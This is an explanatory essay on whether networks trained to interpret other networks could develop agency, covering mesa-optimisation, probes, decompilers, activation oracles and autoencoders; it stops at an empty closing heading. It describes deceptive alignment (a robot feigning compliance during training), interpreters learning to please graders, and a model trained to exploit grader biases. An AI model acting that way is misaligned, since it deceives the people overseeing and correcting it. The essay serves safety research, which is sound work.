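# Can a network trained only to interpret another network become an agent?

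## What would count as agency in an interpreter?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each step affects the next, and its *activations* are the numbers those steps produce when the network processes a particular input. During training, an algorithm scores the network's outputs on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. *Fine-tuning* is a further, usually shorter, round of training on an already trained network. For instance, developers first train a language model to predict all kinds of text, then fine-tune it to answer questions.

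Engineers can therefore read every number in a network and still not know what the network is doing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, may widen as models grow. Closing this gap by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use other networks to do it. An *interpreter* is a network trained to decode or explain another network, called the *target*. Some interpreters read the target's weights and others read its activations. Their output may be computer code or ordinary English.

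If people distrust a network because they cannot see inside it, they have the same reason to distrust a second opaque network used to inspect it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses a version of this problem for training methods that select networks partly by examining their internals. The examiner might have to be better at finding problems than the examined network is at hiding them, and producing such an examiner could require another round of training with the same danger.

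One hopeful reply is that an interpreter might be too simple and narrow to host a dangerous intelligence, yet capable enough to decipher a network that does. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) offers a clear example of a narrow interpreter. Its decompiler learned only to turn the weights of very small networks back into the short programs that generated them, and 73% of the programs it wrote did the same job as the originals. It is hard to imagine such a network having goals. But the reply assumes that an interpreter can be simple enough to be safe and still capable enough to be useful, and a toy decompiler cannot show how far this holds when the target is a frontier model.

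Those who think an interpreter need not become an agent can give three reasons. Its task is narrow and seems to give training little use for general planning. Its objective scores each explanation for accuracy, not for anything the explanation later causes. And a small network may lack the capacity to hold an agent at all. The opposing worry is that an interpreter has to model whatever it reads, so reading a capable agent may require something close to a working agent inside the interpreter. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a system able to reason about optimisation could reuse the same machinery to optimise, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that one can model agents scientifically without being an agent.

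Much of the disagreement depends on what "agent" means. The word covers at least five properties, and a network can have some without the others: internal search among options, an objective that guides the search, an objective about the world beyond the network's own output, situational awareness, and persistence from one input to the next.

### Search and the objective behind it

Hubinger and colleagues give the standard definition for the search part. A system is an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms are optimisers because they search through possible weights. The score that training uses to adjust the network is the *base objective*. Sometimes the trained network is itself an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite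 of "meta"). The objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. It comes out of training because it happened to yield good scores, and it may differ from the base objective.

An optimiser generates alternatives and compares them. A maze planner is an optimiser because it generates possible routes, predicts where each one leads and keeps a route that reaches the exit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching beforehand. A neural network that labels photographs is generally not an optimiser either. Training has tuned its weights to make errors rare, but the network only passes each picture through a fixed series of steps to produce a label, without generating alternatives and comparing them.

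Good performance does not show how a network reaches its answers. Suppose two networks are trained on a single long maze. One might memorise the correct turns, while the other learns a general procedure for finding paths, and both would print the same route and get full marks. A second maze would expose the memorisation, but even success on new mazes is imperfect evidence of search, because a large enough set of well-tuned rules of thumb might also succeed. Bengio and colleagues point out that a chess network can propose a move at once from learned habit, while another program works explicitly through a tree of continuations, and strong play is compatible with either. An interpreter's accurate explanations are therefore evidence that its training worked, but very little evidence of how it produces them.

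The opposite mistake is to read an objective into any behaviour that happens to fit one. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. They observe that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this is not useful.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise account of what an optimiser is, which makes it hard to check whether a given network qualifies. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals. Bengio and colleagues in effect define goal-directedness without search. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, so a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, however it picks its moves. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities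 is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its designers artificially counted one class double. By that standard, an interpreter rewarded only for fidelity to its target is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its trainers also rewarded reassuring explanations. This preference seems rather thin, since it favours a label and need not involve any view about how the world should go. It is still worth watching for, because the scoring of explanations can introduce it even if the interpreter does no search.

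### What the objective is about

Suppose the decompiler did learn to search. Given a set of weights, it might internally draft several candidate programs, work out what weights each would produce, and print the closest match. It would then be a mesa-optimiser by the strict definition, and its mesa-objective would be the fit between program and weights. That objective doesn't include whether anybody reads the program, whether somebody later switches the network off, or which weights arrive next. More powerful search would therefore give better programs without, by itself, giving the network any reason to mislead the reader. Evidence of internal search in an interpreter would be interesting, but far from enough to show that the interpreter is a dangerous agent.

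A mesa-objective becomes a concern when it is about something beyond the network's output. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but "reach something red" earns the same score, so training cannot distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the wrong thing. An interpreter could face a similar ambiguity, because "describe the activation correctly" and "write what the grader will accept" earn the same score as long as the grader catches every mistake. The first objective is about whether the text matches the numbers, while the second is about satisfying a grader, possibly a person, and a search for ways to do that could find deception. Whether training would ever produce the second objective is a separate question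 from whether having it would count as agency.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with the ability to use that knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into self-knowledge, recognition of the current setting (such as a test or real use), and rational action based on both. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. One simple test instructs the model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that replies in German has applied a fact about itself, not just stored it. The decompiler could not take this test, since it takes in weight matrices and outputs lines of code. An interpreter made from a language model can take it, and its training data probably included a good deal about AI systems.

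Persistence is easiest to see in a toy case from Hubinger and colleagues. A robot moves on a grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B. There are five runs, and training can modify the robot only after the first two. If the robot goes to B straight away, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves it alone, and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that cares only about the current run goes to B at once. A robot that wants to reach B in as many runs as possible, and knows how its training works, does better by going to A in the first two runs. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. The robot has a reason to wait only if it has both an objective that spans the runs and situational awareness.

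In this example, the objective's persistence matters, and it is easy to confuse with memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state to keep track of what it has chosen to value. A network's weights might serve as that state. An interpreter that starts afresh with each input can't carry a plan from one input to the next, which limits it, but it processes every input with the same weights, and those could encode the same aim each time.

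All of these properties come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues grade agency along three dimensions: goal-directedness, intelligence, and *affordances*, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Because agency is a matter of degree, their own proposed design restricts two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds a scale for the complexity of goals, roughly measured by the number of steps in the required plan. An interpreter that only writes text for a researcher scores low on affordances, but not zero. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to a sealed computer can act through the people who operate it, and the people who read an interpreter's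 output may decide whether to deploy the target.

### Three kinds of interpreter

How much an interpreter's agency is in doubt depends on how the interpreter was made. At one end are language-model agents that investigate a target with tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which was given a standard set of tools for probing the components of smaller language models. In each round the agent reviews the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component it studied. The agent conducts its search in readable text, follows an objective that the researchers put in the prompt, and carries its findings from round to round. Its agency was built in rather than emerging from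 training, and the underlying model was not trained only to interpret.

It is less clear whether the agency helped. When Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, its explanation matched the published human analyses about as well as the agent's did. The model showed signs of having memorised the published findings on at least one task, which could hide any benefit from the extra experiments. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that good interpretation has to be agentic.

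Interpreters trained from scratch are at the other end. The simplest is a *probe*, usually a single linear layer that reads one property from a target's activations, which is too simple to carry out a search. The decompiler is far more elaborate, but everything it has learned also comes from its interpretive training. If it has any of the five properties, that training must have produced them, so the arguments from narrow task, indifferent objective and small size all apply directly.

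*Activation oracles* fall in between. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to explain activations in plain language, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) places them in a growing family of systems that learn to go directly from a model's internals to an explanation. The oracle is commonly a copy of its target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers fine-tune the copy with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Only those added weights were trained solely to interpret. Such an oracle is no smaller than the model it reads, so the argument from size doesn't apply, and the narrow task and the indifferent objective govern only the last stage of its training. It begins that stage with whatever the target had already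 learned about planning, people or itself.

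## How are interpreters trained, and how narrow is that training?

Whether interpretive training is too narrow to produce an agent depends on what the training consists of, which differs a good deal between designs. A description of a design must specify its inputs, its outputs, the weights training starts from and the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The loss is the base objective in its most concrete form.

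The targets in this section are all transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Interpreters of activations usually take their input from this stream.

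### The linear probe

A linear probe takes in the residual stream *h* at a chosen layer and token and puts out the probability of the one property it reads. For a probe that detects deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the formula

*P* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching learned weight in *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through the function σ, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so a probe for it consists of 4,097 numbers.

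The usual loss is −log *P* for an example that has the property and −log(1 − *P*) for one that doesn't. If the sum is 2, *P* is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the response was deceptive and 2.13 if it was honest. The interpreter's weights start at zero or at random values, and training doesn't change the target network.

Probes often work well despite being simple. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes one for a Gemma 3 model with about a billion weights. Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, it scores the deceptive one higher 99.9% of the time. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov (2026) fine-tuned a model on six datasets, one after another. A probe could then classify, with more than 90% accuracy, whether something had appeared in the first dataset or the last.

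More training data can improve a probe's performance on unfamiliar cases. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false. Probes trained on more of this collection did better in settings unlike those in the collection. Each probe still produced only one number about one property, so measuring another property requires training another probe.

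### The decompiler

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler reads a network's weights instead of its activations. Training it required a very large number of networks with correct descriptions, and hardly any existed, so they generated random programs to serve as the descriptions and compiled them into networks. The programs were in RASP, a small language whose functions correspond to the components of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turned each program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. They then trained the decompiler with the weights as the input and the program as the correct answer.

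Thurnherr and Riesen's generator writes each random program using a pool of variables, which at first holds only the input tokens and their positions. It picks one of five RASP functions, fills in the arguments from the pool and adds the result to the pool. After a while it starts to remove variables once it has used them, and the last one left is the program's output. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly, and kept about 533,000, each 5 to 12 lines long.

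The decompiler is a transformer. One part reads the target's 8 to 42 weight matrices, each flattened into a single input token and labelled with its place and function. The other part writes the program token by token, using four tokens per line to give a function and up to three inputs. Thurnherr and Riesen borrowed this layout from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, but trained their model from scratch. They don't name their loss, but the standard choice for such a network is −log of the probability it gave to the correct next token, which is the probe's loss extended to many possible answers.

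On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs ran without error, 73% did the same job as the original program, and 26% matched it exactly. Some outputs did the same job without matching because different code can have the same effect. In one case, one version took the absolute value of a variable and the other replaced negative values with zero, but the results were the same because the variable was never negative.

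This test was fairly easy. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% behaved exactly like another program in it, so the decompiler's training data probably included many of the test functions in a different form. Tracr's weights are also mostly zeros and neatly arranged, while ordinary training produces dense weights with little visible order. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) later recovered RASP-like programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way, though these were still small models for formal problems. Its method rewrites the network's operations as code, under a simplifying assumption about one type of layer.

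### The activation oracle

To question an activation oracle, which starts as a copy of its target, a researcher runs the target on some text, collects activations from it and writes a prompt for the oracle. The prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, contains a placeholder for each activation, and asks a question, such as whether the text is positive. As the oracle processes the prompt, the researcher's code adds the activations at the placeholders, just after the oracle's second layer:

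*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's original activation at the placeholder, *v* is the target's activation, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable strength. Karvonen and colleagues add *v* to *h* because when they tried replacing *h*, activations at this layer grew 100,000-fold during training. The oracle outputs ordinary text and is trained with the usual next-token loss on the correct answer.

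Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **System prompts (64,000 examples).** A system prompt is a standing instruction to a model, for instance to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from a conversation under such an instruction and answers questions about it, such as what tone the assistant takes.
- **Classification (336,000 examples).** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, on matters such as whether a statement is true or which tense a verb is in.
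- **Context prediction (600,000 examples).** The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. Nobody has to label anything, so the supply is practically unlimited.

They then tested the oracles on four auditing tasks. In each, the oracle had to uncover something the target had learned in fine-tuning, though the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. In the game Taboo, the target gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When the target was following a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle recovered it 59% of the time, against 52%. It also beat earlier internal methods at identifying the gender a target had assumed its user to be.

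The remaining task was to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice, from how fine-tuning changed its activations. An auditing agent scored about 2 out of 5 with the oracle, the same as with a method designed for this task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject. When the comparison includes methods that only talk to the target, the oracle was best or tied for best on every task except the hidden instruction, which simple prompting can get the target to reveal.

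Most of the 2026 improvements change what the oracle trains on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces the system-prompt questions with new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a passage of the target's written reasoning, cuts it in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. For context prediction, the researchers also used text that the target itself had written. They took activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the injection. Together the changes brought the score to 0.435. The researchers consider the gain in capability marginal but found the new oracle much easier to use because its answers were less vague.

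*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later recipe that feeds every layer of the target into the matching layer of the oracle. Its data also differ, with user modelling and context prediction on web text each making up 37.5% of the examples. In most of the rest, the oracle predicts the target's responses, and in 5% it predicts the next step of the target's reasoning.

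### The natural language autoencoder

Questions about activations are useful for training only if someone knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by checking a description against the activation itself. In their system, a *verbaliser* turns an activation into an English description, and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of what the activation contained.

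Both halves start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. A copy of the target has never processed such an input and writes nonsense, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would most likely be using at the point where each snippet stops. The researchers pair each list with the target's activation at that point. The verbaliser learns to write the list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so the verbaliser is first trained on Claude's educated guesses.

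After the warm start, the summaries play no further part. For each activation *h*, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a guess *ĥ*. The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. Training calculates how each of its weights affects the distance between its output and *h*, then adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. This doesn't work for the verbaliser because it outputs words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. A description gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to *h*, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that got higher rewards than its other descriptions of the same activation.

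An extra penalty keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to what they were after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this discourages descriptions that work for the reconstructor but mean nothing to a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

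Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the bottom of the fraction is the error from guessing the average every time. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. After the warm start, the reconstructor might guess (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Each guess has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If further training improves the guesses to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the squared error falls to 0.125 and the FVE rises to 0.75.

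Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report similar values in practice, with an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. The oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, took 90 GPU-hours. An autoencoder does not have to be retrained for every new version of its target, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that it loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions.

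The descriptions also become more informative as reconstruction improves, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A more practical test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the models that grade AI answers. AI agents using an autoencoder could trace the model's odd behaviour to this cause, even without access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools.

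But descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds, in which each verbaliser wrote about a million descriptions. Every test score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at conveying how the target had solved a maths problem or when a passage was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops such information when other details help reconstruction more.

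Their improved verbaliser also reads 28 layers instead of one, along with a condensed version of the activations at earlier tokens. In 50 final rounds of training, an AI judge raises the reward for true claims and lowers it for false ones. This made the claims more accurate, but when Bazzani and Mossing used a judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding a judge also means the verbaliser is trained to score well with the judge as well as to describe the activation.

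### Three senses of "narrow"

An interpreter's training can be narrow in its task, its data or its starting weights. The task is narrow if the interpreter is scored on only one limited type of output. The data are narrow if the examples cover a small range of situations. The starting weights are narrow if they contain no knowledge or skills from earlier training. A design can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another.

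| Interpreter | Task | Data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Narrow: a probability for one property | Usually narrow, but can be broad | Narrow: zeros or random numbers |
| Tracr decompiler | Narrow: compiled weights into RASP code | Narrow: short, randomly generated programs | Narrow: trained from scratch |
| Activation oracle | Broad: any question about an activation | Fairly broad, and more varied data help | Broad: a copy of a language model |
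| Autoencoder's verbaliser | Mixed: a single score, but descriptions of any content | Broad range of text, originally from one layer | Broad: a copy of a language model |

The argument from narrowness applies well to the probe and the decompiler. Even a probe trained on very broad data only gets better at its one judgement.

Oracles are trained on a broader task than the word "interpretation" suggests. About 60% of the original training set is context prediction. Language models acquire their general abilities by predicting how arbitrary text continues, and the oracle does the same thing from an unusual input. The verbaliser is scored on a single distance, but to produce a good description it may have to handle any subject people write about.

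Developers also have good reason to keep broadening the data. Karvonen and colleagues built up their training mixture one dataset at a time and tested the resulting oracles on several models and tasks. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. Part of the benefit came from having more examples, so they also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each, one with context prediction and one without. The more varied mixture did better on most measures, but with either mixture, oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered about 35% of the facts that model had learned about fictional people.

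Oracles gain less from narrow training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that an oracle given extra training on particular narrow tasks could match a linear probe but never clearly beat one. A probe takes far less compute to train and run, so there is little point in an oracle that stays narrow. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles do better close to their training distribution, for instance at predicting neighbouring tokens, and struggle with more realistic problems, such as recognising reasoning that secretly caters to the user's preferences. A developer who wants help with those problems will be tempted to add them to the training data.

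The starting weights matter at least as much as the data. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* replaced the roughly 175 million added weights of a Qwen3-8B oracle with about 295,000 trained numbers, or 0.004% of the size of the model. The result came close to the standard oracle at Taboo. An addition this small can hardly contain the whole skill of reading activations and answering questions in English, so most of that skill must already have been in the language model. Without the addition, though, performance fell to chance, and the small version did clearly worse than the standard oracle at recovering facts about fictional people.

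There is similar evidence for verbalisers. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their explanations were. The loss therefore does not fully determine what a verbaliser writes. In the Haiku 3.5 audit, researchers had taught the target about the graders' biases through documents about an invented Oxford study. The verbaliser sometimes named this study, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. It could do so because it started as a copy of the target.

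An interpreter's broad knowledge does not give it practice in acting. In the standard recipes for all four designs, it gives one answer to one input, and its training never includes what somebody did with the answer. The newer oracle data come closest to rewarding something like planning, because the oracle has to use the first part of the target's reasoning to predict how it will continue.

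## Does explaining a network reward internal search?

A network can learn to search even if its training never involves acting in the world, as long as comparing candidates scores better on the training task than the alternatives do. To analyze this, Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a solution in bits. One bit cuts a set of possibilities in half, so picking one program out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them as it runs by searching for an answer to each case.

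Developers usually use far more computing power to train a network than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect most networks to be collections of well-tuned rules of thumb. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Rules work less well for chess and Go, where the strongest programs of the time used a hand-written search. Most positions in a long game of chess are new, and rules tuned in advance have to cover all of them, while a search only has to handle the current one.

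### Diverse tasks

Hubinger and colleagues express this argument in a small model:

*x*\* = argmax [ (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* ]

*N* is the number of instances of the task. *P* is the total number of bits training can supply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. *x* is the number of bits the network's own search contributes each time it runs, and *f*(*x*) is the number of bits training needs to build a search of that strength. Training uses the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits for tuning and has to divide them among the *N* instances. The network can apply its whole search to whichever instance comes up, so *x* isn't divided. *x*\* is the value of *x* that makes the expression as large as possible, which is what "argmax" means.

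Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*². Strengthening the search a little then requires 20*x*/*N* more tuning per instance for each bit it adds, so it is worthwhile until 20*x*/*N* reaches 1. The best value is therefore *x*\* = *N*/20.

| Instances (*N*) | Best search (*x*\*) | Cost of building it | Tuning left per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
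| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 10 instances, search is hardly worth building. With 200, the best result comes from putting the whole budget into search and none into tuning. Above 200, *x*\* stays at 10 because the budget is limited to *P*. The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the change matters.

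Hubinger and colleagues call several of the model's assumptions questionable. It is unclear what counts as one instance, since the same task can be divided coarsely or finely. The formula puts no limit on *x*, though a real network has limited computing power when it runs. The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on *N*. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of this argument, objects that a useful optimiser must contain knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general but easy if the links are one-way and form no loops. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the effort depends somewhat on *N* and require only that the dependence be small.

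The most doubtful assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing outputs). Another commenter points out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. If tasks overlap like this, adding more of them may reward a better shared policy instead of search.

This assumption matters a lot for interpreters. A probe labels one property by applying the same weighted sum to every input, so one policy covers all its inputs and it doesn't need search. The Tracr decompiler trained on many programs, all built from only five functions. If a function leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, a rule for spotting that pattern helps with every program that uses the function. There may then be far fewer distinct instances than programs.

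An activation oracle reads activations from text on any subject, but they normally come from one target network or its close relatives. To the extent that the target encodes information consistently, the oracle can learn the code once and keep using it. If an interpreter had to read many unrelated targets, the rules it learned on one might fail on the next, because two networks trained separately can represent the same concept with quite different numbers. It might have to work out each new target's code as it runs, perhaps by trying several codes and keeping the one that makes sense of the most activations. The toy model applies to this kind of interpreter better than to any of the others.

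Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by narrowly restricting each system's task, for instance by building many separate services instead of one general system. Training a separate interpreter for each target is one such restriction, and it is practical because oracles take few resources to train. Restricting the questions would have a bigger drawback, because oracles perform better with more varied training data. Neither restriction applies to the language model's original training, which was largely unrestricted.

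### Short programs and fast ones

Compression, like diversity, is a pressure towards search. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a search can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour, because the network stores a method for finding the right output instead of storing the output for each input. This only works if the task has structure to exploit. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing, because the labels have no pattern to compress.

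Decompiling looks like a good candidate for a task that rewards internal search because it is an inverse problem. Tracr can turn a program into weights by following fixed steps, but going backwards means finding a program that would have produced the weights. With five functions to choose from on each line, a 12-line program has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences of functions, before counting the choice of inputs. The shortest decompiler might generate every program in turn, compile it and stop when the weights match. This decompiler would be an optimiser and would need no knowledge of what compiled weights look like, but it would be hopelessly slow.

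*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, bases its main objection on this slowness. People who expect search to emerge often measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores how long the program takes to run. But a neural network's running time is fixed in advance. The post's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates can't be used for better rules, and the post argues that training is unlikely to favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this.

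Evolution, the usual example of an optimiser that produced other optimisers, may be a poor guide here. It had to specify the brain through a limited amount of DNA, which strongly favoured compact designs. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, sets every weight directly, without this constraint.

The post allows an exception for tasks with few regularities for rules of thumb to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. The comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describe an extreme case. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each move the string passes through SHA-256, a function that thoroughly scrambles its input. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. Playing this game well seems to require trying out moves. The commenter who had argued that rules of thumb are enough for any level of performance agreed, and limited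 the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define "realistic".

Interpretation seems closer to the realistic end. Tracr's weights are neat enough that rules should handle much of the decompiling. Ordinary networks look messier, but a probe can often read a property from their activations with one weighted sum, which would be impossible if the information were scrambled. These are the easy properties, though, and there may be fewer shortcuts for recovering a whole algorithm from trained weights. The same commenter also noted that search generalises well only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A decompiler would therefore have to predict the weights that a candidate program would produce, so it would need something like a compiler inside it.

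If limits on running time discourage search, developers might try to use them as a safeguard. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push work back into training. For the extreme case, they offer a speculative conjecture that, among the logic circuits that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers of gates can be a mesa-optimiser. The intuition is that an optimiser does unnecessary work. If a circuit first reasons that a correct answer would serve its goals and then gives it, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning.

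Hubinger later argued that small circuits can still be unsafe. Suppose the most efficient way to handle a large family of tasks is to search for a good policy for each one, and for one task the search finds a deceptive policy. If the whole family is combined into a single task, the smallest circuit for it has to run the same search, so it will sometimes produce the same deceptive policy. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* rejects the premise that search is the most efficient method for modern tasks and networks. Neither argument applies directly to interpreters, because training works with a network of fixed size and running time and doesn't look for the smallest circuit.

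Hubinger and colleagues warn that a time penalty can also make any mesa-optimiser that does arise more likely to have the wrong objective, because a rough proxy for the base objective is usually quicker to compute than the base objective itself. An interpreter may need much less computation to judge whether a description resembles ones that scored well before than to judge whether it fits the activation. A strict time penalty would therefore make search less likely, but any search that did appear would be more likely to aim at plausible text rather than accurate descriptions.

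### Getting there by gradient descent

Training might never produce a search procedure, even if one would get the best possible score. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which should improve the score, so it can build a complicated mechanism only if the partly built versions are already useful. A search that generates and tests programs requires a way to propose candidates, an internal compiler and a way to compare the results. Any one of these may be useless without the other two, so it is doubtful that a decompiler trained from scratch would ever learn all three.

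A search that gradually refines one answer seems easier for training to produce. One round improves the score a little and a second improves it further, so training rewards each added round. An interpreter that starts as a copy of a language model may also already have some of the components this search needs.

The network then needs enough sequential computation to run the search. In a single pass, a transformer with 50 layers can carry out at most 50 stages in sequence, though each stage can do a great deal in parallel. An oracle that answers yes or no gets only one pass over its prompt. A longer answer allows more stages because the network makes a new pass for every token and can use the text it has already written as memory. With a 300-token answer, the same network gets up to 15,000 stages. Hubinger and colleagues list this ability to save and recall intermediate results among the conditions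 that favour mesa-optimisation.

Current training methods leave interpreters little room to use this memory for search. Most of an oracle's training answers are short. An autoencoder's verbaliser writes more, but including drafts and rejected guesses in its text would probably lower its score by making the reconstruction worse. Letting an interpreter reason in writing before it answers would remove most of this limit, although people could then read at least part of the search.

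Programmers could also put the search outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search explicitly reduces the benefit of the network learning its own. Autoencoders are well suited to this. The verbaliser could write 20 descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor could turn each one back into an activation, and a few lines of ordinary code could keep the description that gave the smallest error. Anyone could then check the search's objective by reading the code.

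### Transformers that learn as they predict

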